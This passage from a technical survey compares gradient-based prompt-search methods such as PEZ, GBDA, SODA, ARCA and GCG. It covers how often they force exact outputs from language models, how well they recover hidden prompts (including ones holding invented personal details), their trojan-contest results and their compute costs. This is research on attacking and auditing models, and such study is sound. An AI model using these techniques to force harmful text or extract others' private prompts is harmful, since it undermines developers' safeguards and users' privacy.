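A method that rounded after every step would stay at token 0, because each step would move it to 0.1 and rounding would return it to 0. It would need steps larger than 0.5 to reach token 1. A soft-prompt search would settle wherever the loss was lowest, perhaps at 0.4, where there is no token.

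With longer prompts, PEZ updates every position at once, so several tokens can change in the same step. In the earlier example, where a coordinate search got stuck on "New York", PEZ could in principle move directly to "West Virginia", but only by luck.

Any flip can make the prompt worse, so the last prompt may not be the best one, but Wen and colleagues' pseudocode returns the last one. A search for a target string can avoid this problem by stopping at the first exact match. Skapars and colleagues' pseudocode for their PEZ baseline instead decides when to stop by checking the loss at the continuous vectors, then returns the rounded tokens. Implemented as written, it could return tokens that don't work, because it checked the loss before rounding.

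### Prompts for image generators

Wen and colleagues built PEZ partly to find a short text that makes an image generator produce something like a given picture. They scored prompts with CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space, and minimized

*L* = 1 − cosine similarity between the prompt's vector and the image's vector.

The search ran for 3,000 steps per image, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 then made new pictures from the resulting prompt. A larger version of CLIP, which the search had not used, measured how similar the new pictures were to the original. The table gives the average similarity for 100 images from each of four collections, and higher is better.

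| Method | Tokens | LAION (web images) | MS COCO (everyday photos) | Celeb-A (portraits) | Lexica.art (AI art) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| AutoPrompt-SGD | 8 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| FluentPrompt | 8 | 0.688 | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.702 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
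| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |

CLIP Interrogator writes a caption and adds phrases from a bank of more than 100,000. It needed about 77 tokens to match or beat PEZ's eight-token prompts on three of the collections. The soft prompts did much worse than PEZ, although Stable Diffusion used the same text encoder as the CLIP model in the search. They were probably vectors that raised the CLIP score without describing the picture.

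AutoPrompt-SGD and FluentPrompt both round after every step, and FluentPrompt also adds random noise. PEZ beats AutoPrompt-SGD by less than 0.01 on every collection, so keeping the continuous vectors helped only slightly here. Unlike the full AutoPrompt, AutoPrompt-SGD doesn't test a shortlist of tokens. Wen and colleagues left out the full AutoPrompt because those tests take a lot of computation, so the results don't show whether PEZ is better than it.

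PEZ's image prompts mix relevant words with gibberish. The prompt for a picture of a campfire under the night sky, for example, included "milkyway" and "campfire". Longer prompts kept improving the CLIP score, but the generated pictures were best with about 16 tokens. With more tokens, the search fit details of CLIP that didn't matter to the image generator.

### Prompts for text classification

The other use was to find ten tokens that, placed before a text, help GPT-2 Large classify it. The table gives accuracy in percent on film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and product reviews (Amazon).

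| Method | SST-2 | AG News | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added tokens | 80.8 | 58.3 | not reported |
| AutoPrompt-SGD | 87.6 | 74.4 | 87.8 |
| FluentPrompt | 88.3 | 74.6 | 87.4 |
| PEZ | 88.1 | 77.1 | 87.7 |
| Soft prompt | 93.4 | 92.8 | 94.7 |

PEZ clearly outperforms the other two hard-prompt methods only on AG News. On the two tasks with a baseline, it achieves a little over half the improvement of a soft prompt. Some of the remaining improvement may be impossible with any ten real tokens, and some may be possible but missed by PEZ.

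The learning rates that Wen and colleagues used fit the one-dimensional example. They used only 0.1 to 0.5 for PEZ, but 1 to 10 for the methods that round after every step. Those methods need steps large enough to reach another token, because rounding undoes any smaller step. Wen and colleagues also say that adding up gradients makes PEZ less sensitive to noise in the data. That should matter less for a single target string, because the search uses the same example at every step.

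Hard prompts can also work on models other than the one they were optimized on. SST-2 prompts that PEZ optimized on GPT-2 with a fluency penalty raised the accuracy of OPT-6.7B, a larger model from another developer, from 58.7% to 72.4%. A soft prompt for GPT-2 can't be used with OPT-6.7B because the two models have different embeddings.

Patel and colleagues had less success with PEZ on T5-small, an older Google model, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Accuracy with PEZ was 38%, the same as with no prompt, while the best soft prompt reached 62%. They concluded that PEZ had failed to converge. But about 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model would score about 38% by always answering "no" and about 62% by always answering "yes". The soft prompt may only have switched the model from one constant answer to the other, in which case the experiment provides little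 evidence about either method.

### The 2024 comparison on image prompts

*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* compared PEZ with GCG, random search and several other methods. The team took 100 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, generated ten pictures from each, and used every method to find a prompt for each picture. The searches maximized the CLIP score. The team then compared new pictures generated from the found prompts with pictures generated from the original prompts.

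PEZ's prompts produced pictures closer to the originals than those from GCG or random search, which did about as well as each other. But BLIP-2, which simply captions the original picture, did about as well as PEZ. PRISM, which has a language model revise descriptions of the original based on the pictures they produce, did best.

The order was different for the CLIP score, which the searches were optimizing. All the searches scored higher than the captioner, and GCG did slightly better than PEZ, even though PEZ's prompts worked better in the image generator. The team suggests that GCG relies on a few odd tokens that score highly. For a picture of a goblin, it picked "criticalrole", the name of a web series about Dungeons & Dragons, while PEZ found several relevant words, including "orc", "creepy" and "smiling".

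A prompt optimized to produce a target string doesn't also have to work on a second model, so the CLIP scores are the better guide to how well PEZ would perform on this task. They may still overestimate its performance, because the output must match the target string exactly, whereas an image only has to be roughly right. GCG did better than PEZ in the 2023 trojan detection contest, which used target strings.

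PEZ was also erratic in this comparison. GCG found a prompt close to its best within about 25 steps and then barely improved. PEZ improved more slowly and, in the team's words, "oscillates wildly" around good prompts. Its average prompt scored far below GCG's, but its best ones were about as good. PEZ's results therefore depend heavily on keeping the best prompt from the run.

### GBDA: learning a probability for every token

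A search can adjust how strongly it favours each token instead of moving a vector through the embedding space. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) do this with the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. They built it to test whether small wording changes could make a text classifier give the wrong label. The same method can search for a prompt that forces a string if the target loss replaces their objective.

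GBDA keeps a score θᵢⱼ for every token *j* at every position *i*. Softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, turns these scores into a probability for each token. The model can't take a probability as input, so GBDA gives it a weighted mixture of all the token embeddings. To keep the mixtures close to real tokens, it adds random noise to the scores and calculates the weights with the Gumbel-softmax formula:

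weight of token *j* = exp((θᵢⱼ + *g*ᵢⱼ)/*T*) / Σᵥ exp((θᵢᵥ + *g*ᵢᵥ)/*T*).

Each *g* is a fresh random number from the Gumbel distribution, and *T* is the temperature. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and one draw of the noise changes them to 2.1, 2.5 and −0.3. At *T* = 1, the weights are 0.39, 0.58 and 0.04, a blend of the first two tokens. At *T* = 0.1, they are 0.02, 0.98 and almost 0, nearly a one-hot vector for the second token. Each token's chance of getting the largest weight equals the softmax probability from its original score, which is 67%, 24% and 9% for the three tokens here.

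The formula is smooth, so gradient descent can adjust the scores. Guo and colleagues ran 100 steps with ten noisy draws in each. They then tested up to 100 real texts sampled from the learned probabilities, stopping at the first success. They needed several samples because the search had minimized the loss on mixtures of tokens, and some real texts had a higher loss. The attack reduced the accuracy of a GPT-2 news classifier from 94.8% to 6.6%.

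Those final tests give GBDA an advantage over projecting once, because it can discard samples that fail. But it samples each position independently. If the scores favoured "New" and "West" equally in one position and "York" and "Virginia" equally in the next, half the samples would be "New Virginia" or "West York". GBDA therefore works best once the probabilities are concentrated on one combination.

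Khashabi and colleagues argue that searching over word probabilities has the same weakness as searching over embeddings, because a weighted mixture of tokens is itself a continuous vector. A mixture can produce the target string even if none of its tokens would. A low temperature reduces the problem by making mixtures rare, but it also makes the loss change more abruptly as the token scores change.

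Guo and colleagues list two other limitations of GBDA. It can replace tokens but not insert or delete them, which *SPARTA* (2025) also notes after using GBDA as a baseline. It also needs a score for every vocabulary token at every prompt position. A 20-token GPT-2 prompt requires about a million scores, while a soft prompt of the same length on the smallest GPT-2 has 15,360 numbers.

### SODA: softened tokens with a short memory

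SODA, which Skapars and colleagues introduced in 2025 and revised in 2026, also keeps a score for every token. The name stands for Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam. Adam is a common version of gradient descent that uses running averages of recent gradients, so its steps have roughly the same size whether the gradients are large or small. SODA adds no noise to the scores. It works as follows:

1. Set every token's score to 0 at every position.
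2. Turn the scores into weights with a softmax at a low temperature, and run the model on the resulting mixtures of embeddings.
3. Compute the gradient and update the scores with Adam.
4. Multiply every score by 0.9, so that it decays towards 0.
5. Run the model on the real prompt made of the highest-scoring tokens, and stop if it meets the objective.
6. Otherwise, repeat from step 2. Every 50 steps, clear Adam's running averages. Every 1,500 steps, also replace all the scores with small random numbers.

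These settings are for TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, which the team used for most of its tests. The larger models needed slower decay, with factors of 0.96 to 0.98. Step 5 tests a prompt made of real tokens every time, which isn't possible with PEZ's continuous vectors alone, but a failed test doesn't affect the next update.

SODA also omits Adam's bias correction, which normally compensates for the running averages starting at 0. Without it, SODA takes larger steps after each reset. With a constant gradient, the steps grow to about three times the usual size after a dozen updates and are still twice the usual size at the next reset.

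### Why these searches stall

Skapars and colleagues removed parts of SODA to see which ones mattered. The task was to reconstruct 10,000 random prompts of one to ten tokens. The search received the model's scores for every possible next token at one output position, instead of a target string.

| Version | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| Full SODA | 79.5% |
| With Adam's usual bias correction | 45.5% |
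| Without resets | 44.2% |
| Without decay | 20.0% |
| Softened one-hot vectors alone | 23.4% |
| Plain embedding search | 24.6% |

Plain embedding search adjusts a soft prompt with ordinary Adam and rounds it to the nearest tokens. Switching from embeddings to softened one-hot vectors made no real difference by itself. Skapars and colleagues conclude that the switch helps only because it makes it possible to add decay and resets and to remove Adam's bias correction. With resets and no bias correction, but without decay, the search recovered slightly fewer prompts than plain embedding search.

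Decay probably matters so much because it limits how far one token's score can rise above the others. With ordinary steps of 0.065 and no decay, a token whose score the gradient raises for 1,000 steps reaches a score of 65. If the gradient then starts lowering that score, the search needs hundreds of steps to replace the token. With decay, its score levels off at about 0.6, and another token can overtake it within a few steps. Resets have a similar effect on Adam's running averages, which otherwise keep moving the scores in the old direction.

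On this reading, the searches stall because they change early choices too slowly, even when the current gradient points elsewhere. PEZ can have the same problem. In the one-dimensional example, if the vector drifted up to 5.0, the prompt would still contain token 1, and the vector would need 45 steps back before the token changed.

The size of the effect is less certain because Skapars and colleagues ran plain embedding search with SODA's learning rate and Adam settings, which suited a search with decay. Tuning each version separately might have narrowed the gaps.

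Plain embedding search probably recovered some prompts, even though rounding usually works badly, because of its objective. Many soft prompts can make a model answer in German or produce a given string, but few of them lie near a hard prompt that does the same. A full set of next-token scores rules out most of these alternatives, so a soft prompt that fits it is more likely to be close to the original tokens. Similarly, when Melamed and colleagues fitted soft prompts to texts generated from a hidden prompt, using more texts made the soft prompt reproduce the hidden prompt's effect on the model more closely. With only 25 tokens of output text, even the full SODA recovered just 3.6% of the prompts.

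## How often each method reaches the exact string

Jones and colleagues made the most direct comparison of exact-match rates in 2023, testing ARCA, AutoPrompt and GBDA on fixed targets. The targets were very short online comments that at least half of the human raters had called toxic, with 68 of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. The researchers ran each method five times, from different random starts, for each target and each prompt length from two to eight tokens. A run succeeded only if the greedy output matched the target exactly and the prompt shared no tokens with it. The comparison excludes PEZ because it had only just appeared, and GCG because it did not exist yet.

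On three-token targets, all three methods failed more often than they succeeded, and GBDA succeeded in less than 1% of its runs on GPT-2. Some of those targets may have no prompt that produces them, so the team also calculated a normalized success rate, which counts only the targets that at least one run of any method reached. For three-token targets on GPT-2, averaged over prompt lengths, the normalized rates were 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA.

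Those figures cover only the easier targets. Leaving out the unreached targets raised GBDA's rate from under 1% to 4%, so at some prompt lengths roughly three quarters or more of the targets must have been unreached.

The normalized rate also depends on which methods are compared. Suppose 100 targets count as reached, and ARCA succeeds in 58% of its runs on them. If someone adds a stronger method that reaches another 100 targets, on which ARCA always fails, ARCA's rate drops to 29% even though ARCA has not changed. Normalized rates from different studies are therefore not comparable.

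GBDA could probably have done somewhat better than 4%, because Jones and colleagues ended each search by taking the most probable token at each position, without the sampling and testing that Guo and colleagues had used. They did run eight searches in parallel each time, to bring GBDA's computation closer to that of the other methods.

The second test used the names of the 100 US senators. These rates count every senator, including any that no method reached.

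| Model | Allowed prompt tokens | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | any | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2 | lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J | any | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J | lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

GBDA never exceeded 5%. The team added the lowercase condition because many uninformative prompts were lists of capitalized words, which GPT-2 continued with another capitalized name. Without those prompts, ARCA's success rate on GPT-2 fell by about a quarter and AutoPrompt's fell by nearly half.

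ARCA's advantage seems to grow as the task gets harder. On GPT-2, it succeeded 1.2 times as often as AutoPrompt on names when prompts could contain any tokens, 1.8 times as often when they were limited to lowercase tokens, and twice as often on the three-token phrases. With a fixed target, the two methods differ only in where they take their gradients. When many tokens would help, even a poor gradient estimate puts some of them on the shortlist of 32, so the quality of the estimate matters more when few would.

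### Scores from the trojan detection contest

Maloyan and colleagues compared a wider set of methods, including GCG and PEZ, on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from the 2023 trojan detection contest. Both scores in the table range from 0 to 1. UAT is the universal-trigger search method that Wallace and colleagues published in 2019.

| Method | Forcing score | Similarity to the planted triggers |
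|---|---|---|
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |

The contest called the forcing score an "attack success rate", but it is not the share of exact matches. It is an average of BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the single words and the runs of two, three and four words that two texts have in common. Suppose a target has ten words, and the model's output gets the first six right and the last four wrong. The output then shares 6 of 10 single words, 5 of 9 pairs, 4 of 8 triples and 3 of 7 runs of four. BLEU is the geometric mean of these fractions:

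(6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 × 3/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.52.

An exact-match count would score this output 0. ARCA's 0.358 could therefore mean that it forced about 36% of the targets exactly and got nothing right on the rest, or that it forced very few exactly and got many half right. The winning score of 0.987 is less ambiguous, since nearly all the outputs must have been exact or very close.

The largest gap in the table is between two versions of GCG. Straznickas and colleagues, who won the track for this model, used the mellowmax objective, tuned GCG's settings, started searches from prompts that had already worked for other targets, and threw out any prompt that failed a final check. These changes are compatible with the basic GCG procedure, and together they made far more difference than the choice between ARCA, PEZ and GBDA.

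GCG's score with the public code is therefore a poor guide to what GCG can do. Most contestants finished with forcing scores near 1, and Maloyan and colleagues note that even simple evolutionary searches, which use no gradients, could find prompts that forced the targets. The other methods might also have scored much higher with the same amount of tuning.

The organizers had also trained this model to resist PEZ and GCG. If that training did not include ARCA, ARCA had an advantage here that it would not have on an ordinary model. But ARCA and GCG use similar gradients, so some of the resistance probably carried over.

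Among the five untuned methods, the order in the similarity column is almost the reverse of the order in the forcing column. UAT was last at forcing and first at similarity, and ARCA was the opposite. This probably means very little, because all five scored below the 0.14 to 0.17 that random sentences in the right style would get. The similarity scores are therefore no evidence that any of the five was finding planted triggers.

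### Recovering the original prompt

Skapars and colleagues used a stricter test, in which only recovering the original prompt counts as a success. They ran it on TinyStories-33M with the same 10,000 random prompts they used to test SODA's components, 1,000 of each length from one to ten tokens. SODA and PEZ had up to 100,000 steps, and the team set GCG's and ARCA's iteration counts so that the longest runs would take a similar time.

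The table gives percentages. "Full scores" means the scores for every possible next token at one output position, and "text" means 25 output tokens without scores.

| Method | Whole prompt, full scores | Single tokens in the right place, full scores | Whole prompt, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5 | 83.8 | 3.6 |
| PIA | 19.7 | 30.6 | 0.0 |
| PEZ | 14.1 | 17.7 | 0.9 |
| GCG | 11.8 | 29.1 | 1.7 |
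| ARCA | 10.1 | 15.9 | 1.6 |
| Trained inversion model | 3.9 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

PIA, the Prompt Inversion Attack, first optimizes continuous vectors and then goes through the prompt once from left to right, testing nearby tokens at each position. The inversion model is a separate small network trained on 400,000 examples to predict prompts, so it doesn't search for them.

One-token prompts made up a tenth of the test, so a method that recovered all of them and nothing else would have scored 10%. ARCA scored almost exactly that, and GCG scored a little higher. The differences among PEZ, GCG and ARCA are larger than the margins of error, but all three scores are much closer to 10% than to SODA's score.

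PEZ recovered more whole prompts from the full scores, but GCG recovered far more individual tokens in the correct position. GCG often seems to have found part of a prompt and then got stuck, as a coordinate search does when two tokens have to change together. PEZ more often recovered either the whole prompt or almost none of it.

With text alone, every method did badly, and the order changed again. GCG and ARCA tied, ahead of PEZ. PEZ's margin of error was wider than theirs, at 0.5 percentage points, so ARCA's lead over it is only just clear. PIA fell from second place to last. Skapars and colleagues suggest that PIA's final round of token tests works only if a single prompt fits the output best, which is the case when the output includes the full scores but often not when it is only text.

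### The same searches under two definitions of success

Skapars and colleagues also recorded how often SODA found a prompt that produced the given text but was not the original. They tested prompts of one to three tokens and stopped each search after 1,000 steps. Their figures imply a forcing rate for these searches. With one output token, for example, SODA recovered the original prompt in 0.7% of cases, and these recoveries made up 1.8% of all the prompts it accepted. It therefore accepted a prompt in about 0.7/1.8 = 39% of cases.

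| Output tokens given | Original prompt recovered | Accepted prompts that were not the original | Forcing rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 98.2% | 39% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 92.0% | 39% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 48.8% | 18% |
| 25 | 14.8% | 15.0% | 17% |
| 100 | 16.7% | 0.0% | 17% |

With one output token, the same searches succeed 39% of the time at forcing and 0.7% at reconstruction. The two rates are nearly equal at 25 tokens and equal at 100, because hardly any short prompt other than the original produces such a long text. The model generated every target here from a prompt of the right length, so each target had at least one such prompt. An auditor who chooses a target freely can't be sure that one exists.

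The choice of model and prompts also strongly affects the results. With full scores, SODA's average recovery rate for prompts of one to ten tokens was 79.5% on TinyStories-33M, about 61% on both the smallest GPT-2 and the 1.5-billion-parameter version, 49% on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, and 43% on Qwen-2.5-3B. The larger GPT-2 was no harder than the smaller one, despite having about 18 times as many parameters. The Qwen models' vocabulary is three times as large as GPT-2's, which probably explains much of the drop.

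Random prompts were harder to recover than natural text. On TinyStories-33M, SODA recovered 87.6% of prompts taken from Reddit comments and 95.7% of prompts taken from children's stories like those in the model's training data. The trained inversion model gained even more from familiar text. When Skapars and colleagues trained and tested it on children's stories, it recovered 29.4% of the prompts from 25 output tokens alone, compared with 0.5% for random prompts. A network that has learned what prompts usually look like can infer parts of the prompt that the output doesn't determine, but this doesn't help with random prompts.

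On longer prompts, SODA, PEZ, GCG and ARCA ranked in the same order as with full scores, but PIA came last. The team tested the methods on 5,000 prompts of 15 to 24 tokens that contained invented personal details, such as names and ID numbers. No method recovered a whole prompt. Of the roughly 20,000 tokens of personal information, SODA put 139 in the right place, PEZ 54, GCG 29, ARCA 13 and PIA 2.

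### Random targets at equal compute

*Claudini* (2026) gave each method the same amount of compute to find 15-token prompts that would force five models to output random ten-token targets. The mean loss was 4.43 for GCG, 7.11 for ARCA, 9.24 for AutoPrompt and 11.21 for PEZ, although ARCA did better than GCG on the two Gemma models.

These losses are probably averages per target token. If so, PEZ made no progress on Qwen-2.5-7B, where its mean loss was 11.98. A model that gave all 151,936 tokens in Qwen-2.5's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 11.93. GCG's loss of 4.43 corresponds to a probability of about 1% per token, which gives a total loss of about 44 nats for a ten-token target. Only a total loss below 0.69 guarantees an exact match. Individual runs may have come much closer, but a typical GCG run was far from forcing its target.

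GCG forced nearly all the targets in the trojan contest, but the contest's organizers had trained their model to produce those exact strings. Without such training, a model would almost never write a random string of tokens. The winning team had also tuned GCG for the contest.

ARCA's lead on the Gemma models is uncertain. On Gemma-7B, its mean loss was 3.75 and GCG's was 5.04. But ARCA's results had a standard deviation of 4.5, so it seems to have done very well on some targets and very badly on others.

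### Stricter and looser criteria

Some studies use criteria that don't produce a success rate. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), which examines what optimized prompts look like, kept a ten-token prompt only if Pythia-6.9B continued it with exactly the target text. Each target was a full continuation that the model had generated after an ordinary passage, so a prompt for it was known to exist, though usually a much longer one. This is a strict criterion, but the final collection of 208 prompts for this model includes only successes, so it doesn't show how often the search failed.

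Melamed and colleagues used a much looser standard, the KL divergence between the original prompt and the new one. This is the average amount by which the new prompt lowers the log-probability of texts the model generates from the original. A divergence of zero means the two prompts give every text the same probability. A prompt can score well without reproducing any particular text, because it only has to make the same range of texts likely.

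By this measure, GCG starting from arbitrary tokens did about as well as asking GPT-4 to guess the prompt. An exact-match test would probably have shown a difference between them, since GPT-4's guesses describe what a text is about, while GCG adjusts individual token probabilities. Neither adding a fluency penalty nor removing unusual tokens from the vocabulary improved GCG's results.

### Why PEZ and ARCA change places

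The table shows the main comparisons. A dash means the study did not test the method. Higher is better in every row except the last.

| Test | Measure | ARCA | AutoPrompt | GCG | PEZ | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token phrases, GPT-2 | exact matches on reached targets | 58% | 29% | – | – | 4% |
| Senators' names, GPT-2 | exact matches | 72% | 58% | – | – | 5% at most |
| Trojan contest, Pythia-1.4B | average BLEU | 0.358 | – | 0.068 (0.987 tuned) | 0.052 | 0.056 |
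| Original prompt from full scores, TinyStories-33M | prompts recovered | 10.1% | – | 11.8% | 14.1% | – |
| Original prompt from text, TinyStories-33M | prompts recovered | 1.6% | – | 1.7% | 0.9% | – |
| Random ten-token targets, five models | mean loss | 7.11 | 9.24 | 4.43 | 11.21 | 11.01 |

ARCA reaches the exact string far more often than PEZ in both forcing tests that include the two methods. PEZ does better only in reconstruction from full scores, and does worse than ARCA when the search receives text instead.

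Skapars and colleagues explain PEZ's lead with full scores by saying that gradients are more useful when taken at continuous vectors than at real tokens. That explanation fits SODA and PIA but not PEZ, which also takes its gradients at real tokens and uses the continuous vectors only to add those gradients up.

A likelier explanation is how each method spent its time. In a full run, PEZ computed up to 100,000 gradients and tested no candidates. GCG computed 700 gradients and ARCA about 7,000, and each ran the model on about 490,000 candidate prompts. Full scores contain a lot of information about the original prompt, so each gradient is a fairly good guide to it, and computing more of them helps. With text, gradients from different steps may point towards different prompts that fit about equally well, so adding them up achieves little. Testing candidates still works because the search keeps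 a token only if it actually improves the objective.

The same reasoning applies to forcing, where any prompt that produces the target is acceptable and the search again has only the target text to guide it. The trojan contest and the random targets both fit this pattern.

PEZ's stopping rule in this test, which checked the continuous vectors before rounding, may have added to its trouble with text. Many vectors can produce the right text, so the search could stop at vectors whose nearest tokens don't produce it. This is less likely with full scores, where hardly anything except the original prompt meets the objective.

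Differences between models are harder to explain. In the random-target comparison, PEZ and ARCA had similar losses on Qwen-2.5-7B (11.98 and 12.26) because neither did better than chance. On Gemma-7B, PEZ's loss was 17.12 and ARCA's was 3.75. One possible cause is PEZ's learning rate. How far a vector must move before it rounds to a different token depends on how far apart the model's token embeddings are. Wen and colleagues used learning rates of 0.1 to 0.5 in their classification experiments, while Skapars and colleagues settled on 1.7 for full scores and 2.5 for text on TinyStories-33M. A rate that suits one model could leave PEZ stuck on its first tokens in another, or make it jump between tokens at random. ARCA has no learning rate. It uses gradients only to rank tokens, and doubling the distance between all the embeddings doesn't change the ranking.

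ARCA also differed between the two studies. Jones and colleagues always moved to the best of 32 shortlisted tokens, while Skapars and colleagues drew 700 candidates at random from the top 64 or 128 tokens and accepted only improvements. The later version explores a longer shortlist but can't escape a local minimum by accepting a worse candidate, so some of the gap between the two sets of ARCA results may come from differences in implementation.

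## What a search costs in compute

A GCG step can take about 170 times as much computation as a PEZ step on the same model, so step counts alone don't show how much computation a search used. Counting arithmetic operations (individual multiplications and additions) gives a fairer comparison.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard estimate of how much compute a model uses. If a model has *N* parameters, not counting the embedding tables, a forward pass takes about 2*N* operations per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about 4*N*, which makes about 6*N* for both. The estimate ignores some attention operations whose number grows with the length of the text, but they add very little for a text of 25 tokens.

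The 4*N* figure is for training. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for code, explains that the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs. *TESSERA v2* (2026), which describes models trained on Earth observation data, attributes 2*N* to each set of gradients. A prompt search never changes the weights, so its backward pass could take only about 2*N* if the software skips the weight gradients. The calculations below use the standard 4*N*.

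The estimate of 2*N* operations per token is too low for small models because it leaves out the model's last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds a term for this step. TinyStories-33M has four layers and embeddings of 768 numbers, so by Kaplan and colleagues' formula it has about 28 million parameters outside the embedding tables, and 2*N* is about 57 million operations per token. Scoring all 50,257 possible next tokens takes another 77 million. In a typical model with 7 billion parameters, the same step adds only about 2%.

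### What a fixed budget buys

Take a model with 7 billion parameters, a 15-token prompt and a ten-token target. A forward pass over these 25 tokens takes

2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 25 = 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations,

and a backward pass takes 7 × 10¹¹. Computing one gradient requires both, so it costs 1.05 × 10¹². This is also the cost of a PEZ step, which computes one gradient and tests nothing.

A GCG step that tests 512 replacements costs

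512 × (3.5 × 10¹¹) + 1.05 × 10¹² ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

The gradient accounts for less than 1% of this compute. According to Shin and colleagues, an AutoPrompt step takes about one gradient computation plus one forward pass for each shortlisted token. ARCA computes several gradients per step. The table shows how many steps each method could take with 10¹⁷ operations, where a step is one update of the prompt.

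| Method | Gradients per step | Tests per step | Operations per step | Steps for 10¹⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 1 | 0 | 1.05 × 10¹² | 95,000 |
| AutoPrompt | 1 | 32 | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 8,200 |
| ARCA, short shortlist | 32 | 32 | 4.5 × 10¹³ | 2,200 |
| GCG | 1 | 512 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 555 |
| ARCA, many tests | 10 | 700 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 390 |

The AutoPrompt row and the first ARCA row use Jones and colleagues' settings, and the last row uses Skapars and colleagues' settings. With 32 gradients and 32 tests, gradients take up three quarters of ARCA's computation. Over the whole budget, ARCA tests about 71,000 candidates, compared with 261,000 for AutoPrompt and 284,000 for GCG.

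Skipping the weight gradients would mainly help the methods that rely most on gradients. PEZ could take 143,000 steps instead of 95,000, and ARCA with the short shortlist could take about 3,000 instead of 2,200, while GCG would gain only one step.

### Why iteration counts don't compare

AutoPrompt's steps take less compute than GCG's in the table only because AutoPrompt tests 32 tokens instead of 512. If both tested the same number, their steps would take the same amount of compute. A paper that reports 500 iterations of each method therefore has not shown that the two used equal compute.

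The word "iteration" can also mean different things for the same algorithm. In Jones and colleagues' version of ARCA, one iteration goes through every position, so 50 iterations, their limit, update a 15-token prompt 750 times. Skapars and colleagues count each update as an iteration and allow 700. The numbers of updates are similar, but on the 7-billion-parameter model a full run would take 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations with Jones and colleagues' settings and 1.8 × 10¹⁷ with Skapars and colleagues' settings.

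In Skapars and colleagues' time-matched comparison, GCG and ARCA each needed about 490,700 forward passes, not counting backward passes. If one gradient counts as three forward passes, the totals for all four methods are fairly close, even though two are limited to 700 iterations and the other two to 100,000.

| Method | Iterations | Gradients | Other forward passes | Total, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
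| GCG | 700 | 700 | 490,000 | 492,000 |
| ARCA | 700 | 7,000 | 490,000 | 511,000 |
| SODA | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| PEZ | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |

SODA uses its extra forward passes to test the real prompt. PEZ's extra passes come from a stopping check that is in Skapars and colleagues' version but not in standard PEZ. With that check, the budget of 10¹⁷ would allow about 71,000 PEZ steps instead of 95,000.

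### Measured running times

Operation counts don't translate directly into time. Skapars and colleagues report that 1,000 SODA iterations for a seven-token prompt took about 12 seconds on TinyStories-33M and 30 seconds on the smallest GPT-2, or 12 and 30 milliseconds per iteration. A full search of 100,000 iterations on Qwen-2.5-3B took about 24.7 minutes, or 15 milliseconds per iteration. Qwen was therefore about twice as fast per iteration as GPT-2 and only about 25% slower than TinyStories, which is about 90 times smaller than Qwen.

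A GPU running a small model spends much of its time on overheads rather than arithmetic, which probably explains part of this. The team also used two types of GPU and may have run different numbers of searches in parallel. These times are useful for planning a similar experiment, but they don't show how the compute needed for a search grows with model size.

If all 10,000 prompts in the test set needed a full search on Qwen-2.5-3B, at 24.7 minutes each, the searches would take about 170 days on one GPU.

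Forcing short targets on older models is much quicker. Jones and colleagues report that ARCA's successful runs took an average of 9.2 seconds for two-token targets and 11.5 seconds for three-token targets, while GBDA took 20.4 seconds whatever the length. They found ARCA consistently much faster than AutoPrompt, although each ARCA update takes nearly four times as many operations. ARCA probably needed fewer updates to succeed, and it computes its 32 gradients in one batch. The runs used three types of GPU, so small differences in time mean little.

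*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements for larger models, running GCG with 512 candidates per step on an A100, a data-centre GPU. A step took about 9 seconds and 200 trillion operations on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 4 to 5 seconds and about 100 trillion operations on a Vicuna model of the same size. The estimate of 180 trillion operations for 25 tokens is in the right range, but the match with Llama 2 may be partly luck, because the number of operations depends on how long the texts were.

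On both models, the GPU carried out a little over 22 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the budget of 10¹⁷ operations would last about 75 minutes. PEZ might not reach the same speed because its steps have to run one after another, whereas GCG's 512 tests are independent and can run together or on several GPUs.

The 2023 trojan detection contest limited each method to two days on one A100 GPU, according to Maloyan and colleagues. That allowed an average of 36 minutes for each of the 80 target strings.

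### What raises or lowers the bill

Memory limits how many prompts a GPU can process at once. Jones and colleagues used 32 gradients and 32 candidates, the most they could reliably fit. Computing gradients takes more memory than testing candidates because the GPU has to keep each layer's intermediate results until the backward pass has used them. A search can split a large set of tests into smaller batches, which takes the same number of operations but usually more time.

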